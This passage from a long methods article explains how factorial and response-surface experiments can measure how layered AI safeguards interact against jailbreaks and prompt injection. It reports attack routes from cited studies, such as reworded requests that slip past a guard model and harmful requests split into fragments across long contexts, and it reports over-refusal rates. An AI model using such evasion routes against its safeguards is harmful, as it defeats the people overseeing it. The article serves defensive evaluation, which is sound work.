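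The damage also depends on the model. The unrepaired four-defence stack completed 47.5% of ordinary tasks on Qwen-Max and 50% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Compared with no defences, the stack lowered completion by 30 percentage points on Qwen-Max, 32.5 on DeepSeek and 75 on Gemini. On Gemini, the most common visible symptom was a badly formatted tool call, which may explain part of the difference. A company that tested the stack only on Gemini would reject it as unusable, even though on Qwen-Max it presents a serious but more ordinary trade-off.

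### The case for layering

A single safeguard may still not be enough. By the joint-failure formula, a second layer helps whenever it stops some attacks that the first one misses, which most correlations allow. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo, 2026) tested 15 defences against 19 attacks and found that no single defence was best everywhere, while well-chosen combinations gave substantial safety with little loss of usefulness. The study covered only single messages sent directly to a model, so it did not include the agent failures that Chen and colleagues found.

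Chen and colleagues also found a successful combination, Delimiters with ToolFilter. With no defence, 13.3% of attacks succeeded. Delimiters, which puts boundary marks around outside text, let through 11.2%, and ToolFilter, which limits the tools available for each task, let through 4.2%. If each defence had blocked the same share of attacks in combination as it did alone, the pair would have let through about 3.5%, or 8 of the 240 attacks, but it let through only one. The two defences act at different points, so an instruction that gets past the boundary marks may still fail because the tool it needs is unavailable.

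With the pair, the agent also completed 77.5% of ordinary tasks, almost as many as it did undefended. That figure is probably too high, because the pair stood out among 66 configurations and some of its lead was likely luck. On 40 further tasks, the agent completed 62.5% with the pair and 77.5% without it. Task completion also fell by 15 points on Qwen-Max and DeepSeek. Overall, the pair stops nearly all of the standard attacks but lowers task completion by about 15 points, which many operators would accept for an agent that handles payments.

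In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, combining the six weak safeguards, without the guard model, reduced attack success to 57%, compared with 65% for the best of them alone. But the combination had a false refusal rate of 82%, and the guard model by itself did far better on both measures.

The best argument for a second layer is that the first may be weaker than its test suggests. The guard model's attack success rate of 3% came from the automated search, which left the request unchanged. Alotaibi and Ahmed also had a language model reword the request, with a thirtieth as many attempts. This attack succeeded 22% of the time against the unprotected model and 19% of the time against the guard. The guard's benefit fell from 71 percentage points to about 3, so an operator who relied on it alone would have had almost no protection from the second attack. Another layer would help only if it stopped the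 reworded requests, and most of the other safeguards in the stack did not. Five of the six let through between 19% and 24%. The sixth, a system prompt urging refusal, had been useless against the first attack but cut the second's success rate to 7%.

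## Which combinations should be tested when there are too many?

Every two-level factor added to a full factorial doubles the number of cells, so ten factors need 1,024. Chen and colleagues could test only 66 of the 19,045 stacks that their 13 defences allowed. In a fractional factorial design, the experimenter tests only a subset of the cells. They pick the subset by a rule, so they know in advance which effects the data can separate.

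Suppose a company wants to know how six on-or-off factors change the attack success rate of its assistant:

- A: a safety prompt
- B: an input classifier
- C: an output classifier
- D: access to tools
- E: extended reasoning before the answer
- F: input in a language other than English

A full factorial has 64 cells.

### Sixteen cells instead of sixty-four

Write +1 for "on" and −1 for "off". The company takes all 16 combinations of A, B, C and D, and sets the remaining two factors by multiplication:

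E = ABC and F = BCD

Statisticians call these rules generators. For example, if the safety prompt is on and both classifiers are off, the product ABC is (+1)(−1)(−1) = +1, so extended reasoning is on in that cell. The table labels each of the 16 cells with the factors that are on.

| A and B both on or both off | Only one of A and B on |
|---|---|
| none | AE |
| ABD | ACD |
| ABF | ACF |
| DF | BC |
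| CDE | BDE |
| CEF | BEF |
| ABCE | ADEF |
| ABCDEF | BCDF |

Each factor is on in 8 of the 16 cells, so each main effect is still the difference between the averages of two halves of the data. With the same total number of attempts, the estimate is as precise as in the full factorial.

The design loses information about interactions. To estimate the interaction between the safety prompt and the input classifier (AB), the analyst compares the left column with the right one. But C and E also match in every cell on the left and differ in every cell on the right, so the same comparison also estimates the interaction between the output classifier and extended reasoning (CE). The analyst therefore gets only the sum of the two interactions, a problem called aliasing.

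If the two interactions sum to 10 percentage points, the safety prompt may remove 10 fewer points of harm when the input classifier is on, in which case the company might save money by dropping one of them. Or the output classifier may remove 10 fewer points when the model reasons at length, in which case that classifier needs repair. If one interaction is +10 and the other −10, they cancel and the analyst detects neither.

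A little algebra gives the complete list of aliases. Any factor multiplied by itself is +1, so the generators imply that ABCE = +1 and BCDF = +1 in every cell tested. Multiplying these together gives ADEF = +1. To find the aliases of an effect, multiply it by each of the three products: AB × ABCE = CE. The 15 two-factor interactions fall into seven groups:

AB = CE, AC = BE, AD = EF, AF = DE, BD = CF, BF = CD, AE = BC = DF

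The number of letters in the shortest product is the design's resolution, usually written as a Roman numeral. This design has resolution IV, so main effects are separate from two-factor interactions, but some two-factor interactions are aliases of each other. At resolution III, main effects are aliases of two-factor interactions. At resolution V or higher, two-factor interactions are also separate from each other.

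### When safeguards work in series

Even estimates of main effects are reliable only if interactions among three or more factors are small. Fractional designs rely on sparsity, the assumption that a few effects matter, most of them involve one or two factors, and the rest are close to zero. This assumption often holds in engineering, but safeguards that act one after another can break it because each one removes a share of what the others let through.

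Suppose half of all attacks succeed with no safeguards. Of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the safety prompt lets through 20%, the input classifier 30% and the output classifier 40%, independently of each other. Suppose also that tools, extended reasoning and language make no difference. Because E = ABC, reasoning is on exactly when one or all three of the safeguards are on.

| Reasoning off | Attack success | Reasoning on | Attack success |
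|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 50% | A only | 10% |
| A and B | 3% | B only | 15% |
| A and C | 4% | C only | 20% |
| B and C | 6% | A, B and C | 1.2% |
| **Average** | **15.75%** | **Average** | **11.55%** |

Extended reasoning has no effect on attack success, but it appears to lower it by 4.2 points. Running more attacks in the same cells would make the company more confident in this wrong estimate without correcting it.

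Different generators avoid this without adding cells. With E = ABD and F = ACD, the three-safeguard interaction is aliased only with other three-factor interactions, so it can't be mistaken for a main effect. Analysing the logarithm of the attack success rate also removes the false effect here, because independent filters don't interact on that scale. But the logarithm is undefined for a cell with no successful attacks, and safeguards that tend to miss the same attacks interact on the log scale too.

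There is some direct evidence that language models can violate sparsity. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) tested five changes to the design and training of a small model, using 16 of the 32 possible combinations and training each one twice. A standard method for experiments without repeats estimates the noise from the spread of the effects, assuming that most of them are zero. Many of the effects in this study were real, so the method's noise estimate was about six times the level measured from repeated runs. The method detected only three effects, while the repeated runs showed ten, six of them interactions. The study measured how well the models predicted text, so attack success rates may behave differently, but a lab would be unwise to skip repeats because of the sparsity assumption.

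### Thirty-two cells

With twice as many cells, the company can let the first five factors take all 32 combinations and set F = ABCDE. The only product equal to +1 is then ABCDEF, which has six letters, so the resolution is VI. Each two-factor interaction is aliased with one four-factor interaction (AB with CDEF, for example). If the four-factor interactions are negligible, the company can estimate all 15 two-factor interactions separately. Three-factor interactions are still aliased in pairs, such as ABC with DEF.

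*Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) describes a medical experiment called ENACT that used a half-fraction of this size. ENACT randomly assigned 638 clinicians, managers and audit staff to 32 of the 64 possible versions of a feedback report. The researchers used only half of the combinations for logistical reasons. They estimated every main effect, every two-factor interaction and a preselected half of the three-factor interactions.

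Half of the cells remain untested, and one of them may be the configuration the company wants to ship. In Sengupta's experiment, the best of the 16 models had all five changes. One of those changes, an extra gate in the attention layers, had an average effect close to zero. Sengupta never trained a model with only the other four changes, and therefore couldn't tell whether removing the gate from the best model would help. A company with a preferred configuration should add that cell to the fraction, along with the cells one change away from it.

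### Follow-up runs

A lab can also start with 16 cells and add more once it knows which aliases matter. The added cells must be new ones, because repeating the original cells does not separate aliased effects. One of Sengupta's interactions was 0.0108 in the first set of runs and 0.0124 in the second, so it is very likely real, but the repeats could not show whether it involved two of the changes or the other three.

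To separate AB from CE, the company can run 16 new cells with the reasoning setting reversed (E = −ABC) and the rule for F unchanged. In the combined 32 cells, all nine two-factor interactions that involve A or E are separate from every other two-factor interaction. BC is still mixed with DF, BD with CF, and BF with CD. Reversing every factor at once, a common repair for resolution III designs, would waste money here because it reproduces the same 16 cells. For example, cell ADEF becomes cell BC, which is already in the table.

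If only the AB interaction matters, three new cells are enough: A alone, B alone, and A with B. Together with the all-off cell, they form a two-by-two experiment in which C and E never change, so the CE interaction cannot contribute to the estimate. The result applies only to deployments where the other four factors are off. The company should rerun the all-off cell at the same time, in case the model's provider has changed something since the first round.

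### Screening a long list of factors

When the list of factors is long, a lab may first want to discard the ones that don't matter. Plackett–Burman designs, from 1946, do this with few cells. Twelve cells can estimate the main effects of up to 11 two-level factors, and each factor is on in half of the cells. *Causal inference of Plackett-Burman designs in applications* (2026) reanalyses a 12-run experiment with four outcomes and selects the same five factors for the next stage as the original study did.

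The drawback is that every main effect is partly mixed with many two-factor interactions. In the 12-cell design, a 30-point interaction between two factors raises or lowers the estimated main effect of every other factor by 5 points. Several large interactions can make the ranking of factors badly wrong.

Screening can also discard a very important factor. In Litvak's phishing experiment, the user prompt had a large interaction with the system prompt but a main effect close to zero, so a ranking by main effects would put it near the bottom even with perfect estimates.

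Newer methods don't necessarily fix this. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) criticises the classical designs for ignoring prior knowledge and earlier results, and trains a neural network to choose each next configuration. But it assumes "strong heredity", meaning that two factors interact only if each has a main effect. The phishing result comes close to violating that assumption. For safeguards, it is safer to keep any factor with a plausible mechanism for interfering with another, whatever its main effect.

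### Covering arrays

Software testers often use a different kind of subset, the covering array. A pairwise array contains every combination of values for every pair of factors at least once. For the company's six factors, six cells are enough:

none, ABE, CDE, ABCF, ADEF, BCDF

The list includes all four on/off combinations of every pair of factors. If a bug appears whenever the input classifier runs together with tool access, it will show up in the BCDF cell.

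This works well for ordinary software. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that in studies from 1999 to 2004, most failures depended on one or two parameters, progressively fewer depended on three or more, and nearly all involved at most six. NIST therefore recommends covering all combinations of four to six factors where strong assurance is needed. The six cells above fall well short of that. They never combine A, B and D, so they would miss a fault that occurs only when the safety prompt, the input classifier and tools are all present.

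A covering array doesn't measure effects. If attacks succeed more often in the ABCF cell than elsewhere, six cells are far too few to identify the factor or pair responsible. *TestifAI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of covering arrays in deep learning, where researchers have used them to produce varied tests but not to predict how combinations change a model's behaviour.

They also assume that a bad combination fails reliably, whereas a language model may fail on only a few inputs. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested models on questions about images after degrading both the image and the text of the question. Each question had 400 versions, which combined five kinds of image damage with five kinds of text damage, each at four strengths. For two Qwen models, 26–29% of the questions that passed under each change alone failed under at least one combination, although fewer than 0.6% of the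 combined tests failed.

Wan and Wang then compared ways of choosing 25 tests per question. Pairwise covering arrays found 53–57% of the vulnerable questions, and starting with the most severe damage found 65–68%. Starting with combinations that had made other models fail found about 80%. The study measured wrong answers, not safety failures, but the comparison suggests that a lab with results from earlier models should use them to decide which combinations to test first.

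Fractional factorials can also serve as covering arrays. The 16-cell design contains every combination of settings for any three factors, and the 32-cell design contains every combination for any five. A lab that has the resources to run these designs can estimate effects as well as get coverage.

### Factors that need retraining

All six factors are easy to switch. Suppose the company adds a new safety-training recipe as a seventh factor. Changing the recipe means training another model, so the company trains two models with the old recipe and two with the new one, and runs each of the four in all 16 cells.

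Statisticians call this a split-plot design. The name comes from farming, where a researcher might irrigate whole fields and then split each field into strips for different seeds. Here the trained models are the fields and the configurations are the strips.

The analysis has to allow for two kinds of chance variation. Models trained with the same recipe differ from each other, say with a standard deviation s, and individual attack attempts vary too, with standard deviation σ. With m models per recipe and N attempts in total,

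variance of the training effect = 2s²/m + 4σ²/N

If s = 3 percentage points, m = 2, N = 1,600 and the attack success rate is about 20%, then σ is 40 points, the variance is 9 + 4 = 13, and the standard error is 3.6 points. More attacks would shrink only the second term, so getting the standard error below 3 points requires more training runs. An analyst who treated all 1,600 attempts as independent would report a standard error of 2 points and might attribute to the new recipe a difference that arose by chance in training. Training one model per recipe, as Meng and colleagues did for their pairs of defences, gives no estimate of s.

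Interactions between the training recipe and the easy-to-change factors are easier to estimate than the effect of the recipe itself. Every model runs both with and without the input classifier, so if one model happens to be unusually safe, that cancels out when its two results are compared. Four models may therefore be enough to show that the classifier adds less after the new training, unless the classifier's benefit also varies from one training run to the next.

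### The same prompts in every cell

Harmful requests differ greatly in how easily they succeed, so an evaluator should use the same ones in every cell. *TCARD* (2026) gave the model the same 200 maths problems with every prompt it tested, so differences in score could come only from the prompt. It screened 15 possible prompt components by testing 21 of the 455 possible combinations of three.

If ρ is the correlation between outcomes on the same prompt in two cells, and each cell has n prompts,

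variance of the difference between two cells = 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n

Alotaibi and Ahmed found a correlation of 0.62 between two runs of the same attack. At that correlation, an evaluator who reuses the same prompts in every cell needs only 38% as many as one who uses a fresh set in each. The reduction will be smaller if a safeguard changes which requests succeed.

Reusing prompts also makes the data look larger than they are. A hundred prompts in 16 cells produce 1,600 responses but cover only a hundred requests. The variance of the average attack success rate is 1 + 15ρ times what it would be with 1,600 unrelated prompts. With ρ = 0.62, that is about 10 times, so the responses estimate the average about as precisely as roughly 155 independent ones would. Prompts written from a shared template form clusters in the same way.

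A simple remedy is to calculate the effect or interaction for each prompt, average the results, and take the standard error from their spread. If the prompts come in families, the calculation should use one figure per family.

Disagreement between judges is sometimes the largest source of error, ahead of the prompts and the cells. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found this on the AILuminate safety benchmark. Using three prompt wordings and three judges was projected to cut the standard error by 49%, with 9 times as many runs as a single configuration. A full factorial with five wordings, three judges and eight repeats would have cut it by only a further 5%, with 120 times as many runs as a single configuration.

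### How many attempts does an interaction need?

The most serious objection to factorial testing is that interactions are expensive to measure. By the earlier formula, a main effect in a balanced factorial with N attempts has a standard error of 2σ/√N. In a two-by-two experiment, an interaction is a difference between two differences, so it involves four averages of N/4 attempts each:

standard error of an interaction = √(4 × 4σ²/N) = 4σ/√N

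The interaction estimate has twice the standard error of the main effect estimate. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, the ratio of its size to its standard error is one quarter of the main effect's. Because standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, matching the main effect's statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect) takes 4² = 16 times as many attempts.

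*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, explains when this rule doesn't apply. An interaction as large as the main effect needs 4 times the sample size. An interaction twice as large, as when a safeguard works in one setting and does nothing in the other, needs the same sample size as the main effect. The invented filter, with a main effect of 13 points and an interaction of 10, needs about 7 times the sample size. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* reports the same scaling for medical trials, where detecting an interaction of 0.6 standard deviations takes 664 patients and detecting one a quarter of that size takes 10,624.

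Suppose again that about 20% of attacks succeed. The company needs about 500 attempts to have an 80% chance of detecting a main effect of 10 percentage points, and about 8,000 to have the same chance of detecting an interaction of 5 points. With 500 attempts, it would have a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. Gelman adds that statistically significant estimates from a test this weak are on average more than three times too large.

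The 8,000 attempts are spread over the 32-cell design, with 250 per cell, and every attempt contributes to the estimates of all 15 two-factor interactions. Testing 15 interactions at the usual 5% threshold gives a 54% chance of at least one false alarm when none are real. Sengupta widened the margin of error to allow for this.

Noise can also look like interaction in a large table of results. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) examines how much the ranking of models depends on the kind of attack or request, using two benchmarks. On SORRY-Bench, this interaction seemed to account for 20% of the variation, but simulated data with the same sampling noise and no interaction produced 84% of that figure. On HarmBench, the interaction was real, accounting for 18.5% of the variation compared with about 6.5% in the simulation.

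### Leaving the interactions out

Because of these sample sizes, many researchers run a factorial experiment but analyse it as if there were no interactions. *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments* (Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich, 2025) reviewed 27 factorial experiments published in leading economics journals. Nineteen used a "short" model, which leaves out the interactions. Adding the interactions back caused more than half of the results to lose statistical significance.

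The "long" model, which includes interactions, estimates the effect of each treatment when the others are absent. This simple effect has a standard error about 1.4 times that of a main effect. Some results would have lost significance for that reason alone, so the loss doesn't mean that half of the findings were false. The more basic mistake is to present one effect as the other. In a balanced experiment, the short model, without interactions, estimates a main effect even when the reader needs a simple effect.

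It is also unsafe to test for an interaction first and drop it if it isn't significant. An analyst who follows this rule with a 10% chance of detecting a moderate interaction will usually drop one that exists. It is better to decide before the experiment which effect the company needs to estimate, and to report the interaction with its margin of error even when that range includes zero.

### Cheap attacks and expensive attackers

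The factor of 16 matters more when each attempt takes more resources. A lab can manage eight thousand automated attempts, since Litvak's study alone collected 220,000 decisions. Long agent tasks take more resources. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) crossed six factors in 144 agent runs but ran each combination only once, so it couldn't directly measure how much results vary between identical runs.

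No lab will use human red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the safeguards by hand, to detect an interaction of 5 points. If each attempt took an hour, 500 attempts would take 500 hours, but the 8,000 needed would take one person more than four years of full-time work.

A sensible compromise is to use automated attacks to map the interactions, then have human testers examine the few cells that look weakest or where a mistake would do the most damage. However, automated attacks may miss weaknesses that people would find. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the guard model stopped nearly all of the automated search but almost none of the reworded requests. Some of the human testing should therefore go to cells that looked safe in the automated tests.

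### When cells go missing

Cells that go missing by accident usually lack the balance of those left out by a planned fraction. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, planned 242 configurations but ran only 167 because of rate limits and database problems. The study found that it could still estimate all 22 main effects and 28 two-factor interactions, but with less power. One factor had no data at one of its four levels, so no analysis could estimate that level's effect.

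Bhatti and Vaddina had more trouble with a public dataset of attacks hidden in the instruction files that agents load. It covered six attack templates and five models, but 9 of the 30 combinations were missing. If a template ran only on the weaker models, its high success rate could come from the template or from those models, and there is no way to tell which from the data.

Bhatti and Vaddina tried to estimate how much of the variation in attack success came from the choice of template. The estimate was 33.6% using all the available cells, but 4.5% using only the three templates that had run on every model. Neither figure is reliable, because the first mixes the effects of templates and models and the second leaves out half of the templates. Both figures were larger than simulations in which templates made no difference would produce, so Bhatti and Vaddina kept the conclusion that templates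 matter but dropped the estimate of how much.

Missing cells can even make a safeguard look harmful. In another dataset, AgentDojo, one defence seemed to raise the rate of harm to 41.7% because the defended runs had faced only one family of attacks, while the undefended runs had faced fifteen, most of them weaker. When Bhatti and Vaddina compared runs against the same family, every defence lowered the rate, and on GPT-4o the strongest cut it from 47.7% to 6.8%.

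## How can settings that vary by degree be mapped?

An operator can switch a system prompt on or off, but many other settings vary by degree, such as temperature, a classifier's threshold, the reasoning budget, the length of the context and the number of attempts an attacker gets. Testing such a setting at two values can show that it matters, but not where harm becomes unacceptable or whether the effect levels off in between. Evaluators can estimate both by fitting a response surface, a function that predicts an outcome from several settings at once, including combinations that nobody tested.

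Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, crossed two graded settings. They split harmful requests into fragments, scattered them through unrelated text, and asked the model to reassemble them. The table shows how often GPT-oss-120b, an open model, did not fulfil the request.

| Reasoning effort | No added text | 64,000 tokens of text |
|---|---|---|
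| Low | 72% | 12% |
| Medium | 91% | 40% |
| High | 92% | 63% |

Going from low to high effort adds 20 percentage points without the extra text and 51 points with it, so the two settings interact. The effect of effort is also nonlinear. Without the extra text, medium effort gives almost all the benefit of high effort, and a test of only low and high effort would not have shown this.

### The method and its model

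The statistician George Box and the chemist K. B. Wilson introduced response surface methods in 1951, in *On the Experimental Attainment of Optimum Conditions*. In *Statistics as a Catalyst to Learning by Scientific Method Part II* (1999), Box recalls that when he suggested designed experiments to engineers at the chemical company ICI, they said they had tried them and they didn't work. The engineers had planned huge factorials in full at the start, when they knew least about the process, and had abandoned them after a few runs showed that the ranges were wrong. Box and Wilson instead worked in small batches of runs, using each batch to plan the next.

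They approximated the unknown surface with a simple polynomial over a limited region. For two settings x₁ and x₂, the second-order model is:

y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₁₁x₁² + b₂₂x₂² + b₁₂x₁x₂

The linear terms (b₁ and b₂) tilt the surface, the squared terms (b₁₁ and b₂₂) bend it, and the cross term (b₁₂) lets the effect of one setting depend on the other. Analysts usually code each setting so that −1 is the lowest tested value and +1 the highest.

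For a yes-or-no outcome such as a successful attack, y is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm. The model is then a logistic regression with squared and cross terms. Using the log-odds prevents the model from predicting a harm rate below zero, which a polynomial fitted directly to percentages can do.

### A worked example

Suppose a company has fitted this surface to its assistant (the numbers are invented):

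log-odds of harm = −3 + 0.8t + 1.0c + 0.6tc

Here t is temperature, coded so that t = −1 is a temperature of 0 and t = +1 is a temperature of 1, and c is how permissive the output classifier is. At c = −1 the classifier blocks any answer with a harm score above 0.1, and at c = +1 it blocks only answers with a score above 0.9. Both squared terms are zero to keep the arithmetic short.

| Harm rate (invented data) | Strict classifier (c = −1) | Permissive classifier (c = +1) |
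|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 (t = −1) | 1.5% | 3.2% |
| Temperature 1 (t = +1) | 2.2% | 35% |

Starting from the strict corner, raising the temperature adds 0.7 percentage points and loosening the classifier adds 1.8. A team that tested each change separately and added the results would expect a rate of about 4% with both, but the actual rate is 35%. Adding the changes in log-odds gives 4.7%, which is hardly better.

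Now suppose the company accepts a harm rate of up to 5%. The log-odds of 5% are log(0.05 / 0.95) = −2.944, so a setting is acceptable when

−3 + 0.8t + c(1 + 0.6t) ≤ −2.944

Solving for c gives the boundary:

c ≤ (0.056 − 0.8t) / (1 + 0.6t)

At temperature 1, c must stay below about −0.47, which means blocking everything that scores above 0.31. At temperature 0.5 (t = 0), the limit is 0.06, or a score threshold of about 0.52. At temperature 0, the limit is 2.14, which is far outside the tested range, so every tested value of c passes.

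### Where to put the test points

With two settings, the four corners are enough to estimate the linear and cross terms, but they can't show whether the response curves. A central composite design adds two kinds of point. Centre points have every setting at its middle value. Axial points, also called star points, have one setting at −α or +α and the others at their middle values. For two settings, the design therefore has four corners, four axial points and the centre.

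The company doesn't have to run all the points at once. Groemping explains in *CentralCompositeDesigns*, the manual page for a statistics package, that an experimenter can estimate only the sum of the squared terms from the centre points, and can add the star points if that sum looks important. In the worked example, the log-odds at the corners average −3, the same as at the centre, so there is no sign of a bend. If the centre had come out at −2.2, or 10% harm, the company would need the star points to find out which setting caused the bend. An upward bend in one setting can also cancel a downward bend in the other, so the centre can match the corner average even when both settings have a bend.

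The designer chooses the distance α, often to achieve rotatability, which makes the prediction equally precise in every direction from the centre. Course notes from Montana State University give the condition for this, which for a design with F corners comes to (F + 2α⁴) / F = 3, so α⁴ = F. With four corners, α = 1.41. This is a problem for temperature, because t = −1.41 would mean a negative temperature, −0.2. The company can set α = 1 and lose rotatability, or move the corners inward to temperatures of about 0.15 and 0.85 and never test the extreme combination.

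Moving the corners inward is risky here because the harm is concentrated in one corner. The same objection applies to Box–Behnken designs, a popular alternative that has no corner points. Their predictions are less precise near the corners, according to the documentation for JMP, a statistics program.

Rotatability also assumes that every run is equally noisy. Far fewer attacks succeed at the 1.5% corner than at the 35% corner, so with the same number of attempts, its log-odds estimate has about 16 times the variance. The company should therefore run more attempts where the system looks safe.

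The reduction in cells grows with the number of settings. For the five settings named at the start, the second-order model has 21 coefficients. A full factorial with three levels per setting needs 243 cells, while a central composite design needs 27: half of the 32 corners, ten axial points and the centre.

### The acceptable region

Box and Wilson were looking for the best operating conditions. In the worked example, the best setting is the strict corner, which is predictable without an experiment, but it probably also blocks many legitimate answers. The company needs to know how far it can relax the settings before harm passes 5%.

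Even the best combination of settings can be unacceptable. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, the best cell, high effort with no added text, still produced harmful answers 8% of the time, so no cell in that table would meet a 5% limit.

The boundary is estimated from data, so it has a margin of error. *Robust Super-Level Set Estimation using Gaussian Processes* (2018) defines the problem as finding the largest region in which a function exceeds a threshold with high probability, which suits safety work. The table applies this to the worked example, assuming 1,000 independent attempts at each corner and a model of the right form.

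| Temperature (invented data) | Estimated limit on c | Limit with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.47 | −0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | −0.11 |
| 0 | None in the tested range | None in the tested range |

A company that set c at exactly −0.47 would have about an even chance of exceeding its own limit.

False refusals need their own surface. Suppose they stay tolerable only while c is above −0.5. At temperature 1, the estimated limits then allow only values of c between −0.5 and −0.47, and the cautious limit allows none. At temperature 0.5, c can be between −0.5 and −0.11. The false refusal surface can also be steep. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), Claude Haiku's refusal rate on questions with a false premise rose from 0% to 89.6% as the context grew from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens.

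It also matters who controls each setting. If the company fixes the temperature at 0.5, it can use the limit for 0.5. If its customers choose the temperature, the classifier has to be strict enough for temperature 1.

Attackers choose how many times to try, unless the company sets a limit. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 responses to each unchanged request at a temperature of 0.8 in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. Keyword matching counted at least one response as a success for every request, and a model judge did so for half of the requests. In the worked example, if attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success stays under 5% for only three attempts, even in the strict corner.

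### Sampling near the boundary

A second-order polynomial has only one bend per setting. A Gaussian process is more flexible. It assumes that nearby settings give similar results, and it returns a prediction and a standard deviation for every point. The case of a single tested setting, with noise ignored, shows how it works. Let m be the expected log-odds before any testing, s the standard deviation around it, and y the result. For a new setting at distance d,

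ρ = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

prediction = m + ρ(y − m)

standard deviation = s√(1 − ρ²)

where ℓ is the distance over which results stay similar. With m = −3, s = 1 and y = −1, a close neighbour with ρ = 0.8 gets a prediction of −1.4 and a standard deviation of 0.6. A distant setting with ρ = 0.1 gets −2.8 and a standard deviation of almost 1, so the test has taught the evaluator next to nothing about it.

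The evaluator can use these two numbers to decide what to test next. Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026), in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, describe a rule called Straddle, which picks the setting with the highest value of

1.96 × standard deviation − |prediction − threshold|

Here are three candidates for the 5% boundary, where the threshold is −2.944:

| Candidate (invented data) | Prediction | Standard deviation | Straddle value |
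|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.9 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| B | −2.5 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| C | −0.6 | 0.5 | −1.36 |

Straddle picks B, which is fairly close to the boundary and poorly known. C is just as uncertain but almost certainly fails, so testing it would be a waste. A simpler rule would test the setting whose side of the threshold is least certain, which is A. But the evaluator already knows A well, and according to *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024), this rule can get stuck on points extremely close to the threshold. The paper adds a small constant to the rule to keep it exploring.

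Google DeepMind has tried Gaussian processes in AI evaluation, but to choose prompts rather than settings. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used earlier results from other models to predict which inputs a new model would fail on. The method needed 8 to 65 times fewer samples than the alternatives to estimate a failure rate within one percentage point. Its advantage was smaller without earlier results. On benchmarks that no model had yet been tested on, one version beat random sampling on six of nine datasets.

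### A search for the best guardrails

*Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) treated safeguards as settings for a program to tune. Abdulkadir put Mistral-7B-Instruct behind four safety instructions, each on or off, and a classifier with three modes. The classifier blocked nothing in "none" mode, answers with a harm score of at least 0.5 in "mild" mode, and answers with a score of at least 0.8 in "strict" mode. (The last two names look reversed, since a cut-off of 0.8 blocks less.) Abdulkadir tested all 48 configurations at the same fixed temperatures, each on 50 malware requests, 50 jailbreaks and 50 harmless prompts.

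Optuna, a standard tuning program, then searched the same 48 configurations for the lowest weighted score. The two attack success rates counted for 40% each, and harmful answers to harmless prompts and response time for 10% each. Optuna ran 24 trials with ten prompts of each kind, and Abdulkadir retested the best five in full. The search found configurations about as good as the best in the full grid in roughly an eighth of the time. It used 1,470 prompts, including the retests, while the grid used 7,200.

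The search worked, but jailbreak success was still between 88% and 100% throughout the published results. A program that minimises a score always returns a best option, even when every option is bad, and this score had no cutoff to rule out a jailbreak rate such as 90%. The weights also let a fall in malware success offset an equal rise in jailbreak success.

The search also does not show how configurations close to the winner perform. Optuna concentrates its trials where the score looks promising, and with ten prompts, a single answer moves a rate by ten percentage points. An operator who later had to drop one instruction would have little idea what to expect. Averages over the full grid are more informative. Malware success was about 50% with no filter, 47% with the cut-off at 0.8 and 44% with the cut-off at 0.5, a modest decline, as expected. The study's example of the filter's benefit,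 a drop from 48% to 38% in one pair of cells, is mostly noise.

The jailbreak figures may be counting refusals as jailbreaks. The same classifier both filtered and judged the answers, and it scored each answer together with the request. If it used a cut-off of 0.5 as a judge, then in "mild" mode every answer that got past the filter would have counted as safe. The 90% of "successes" could then only be stock refusals, which the classifier flagged because of the requests that preceded them. Abdulkadir acknowledges that using one classifier for both jobs biases the results. Repeating the evaluation with a separate judge would show whether this happened.

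### Cliffs

All of these methods assume that small changes in a setting have small effects, which is not always true. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, used reasoning models to score messages for harm under a limit on output tokens. If the hidden reasoning used up the limit, the model returned nothing, and the software recorded a default score as if the check had taken place. With a limit of 16 tokens, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no valid scores in 100 tries each. To return valid scores half the time, o3 needed a limit of 46 tokens for harmless messages and 117 tokens for harmful requests with an adversarial ending. A limit of 80 tokens would therefore produce real scores for most harmless messages but default scores for most of the attacks.

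A quadratic can't stay flat over most of a range and then drop sharply at one end. Using the logarithm of the token limit would help, and Box notes that such transformations make simple polynomials much more useful. Gaussian processes also have trouble with abrupt changes. Betti and colleagues simulated a ball that rolls over two hollows and settles in one, and tried to map which launch conditions lead to each hollow. The Gaussian process with Straddle did well at first but never reached an accuracy score (F1) of 0.97 within 250 simulations. Methods that learned only the pass-or-fail label, without modelling the ball's position, did. But their simulator gives the same result every time, whereas a language model near the boundary between passing and failing passes on some attempts and fails on others, so an evaluator would need repeated runs to label a single point.

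### Beyond the tested range, and on other models

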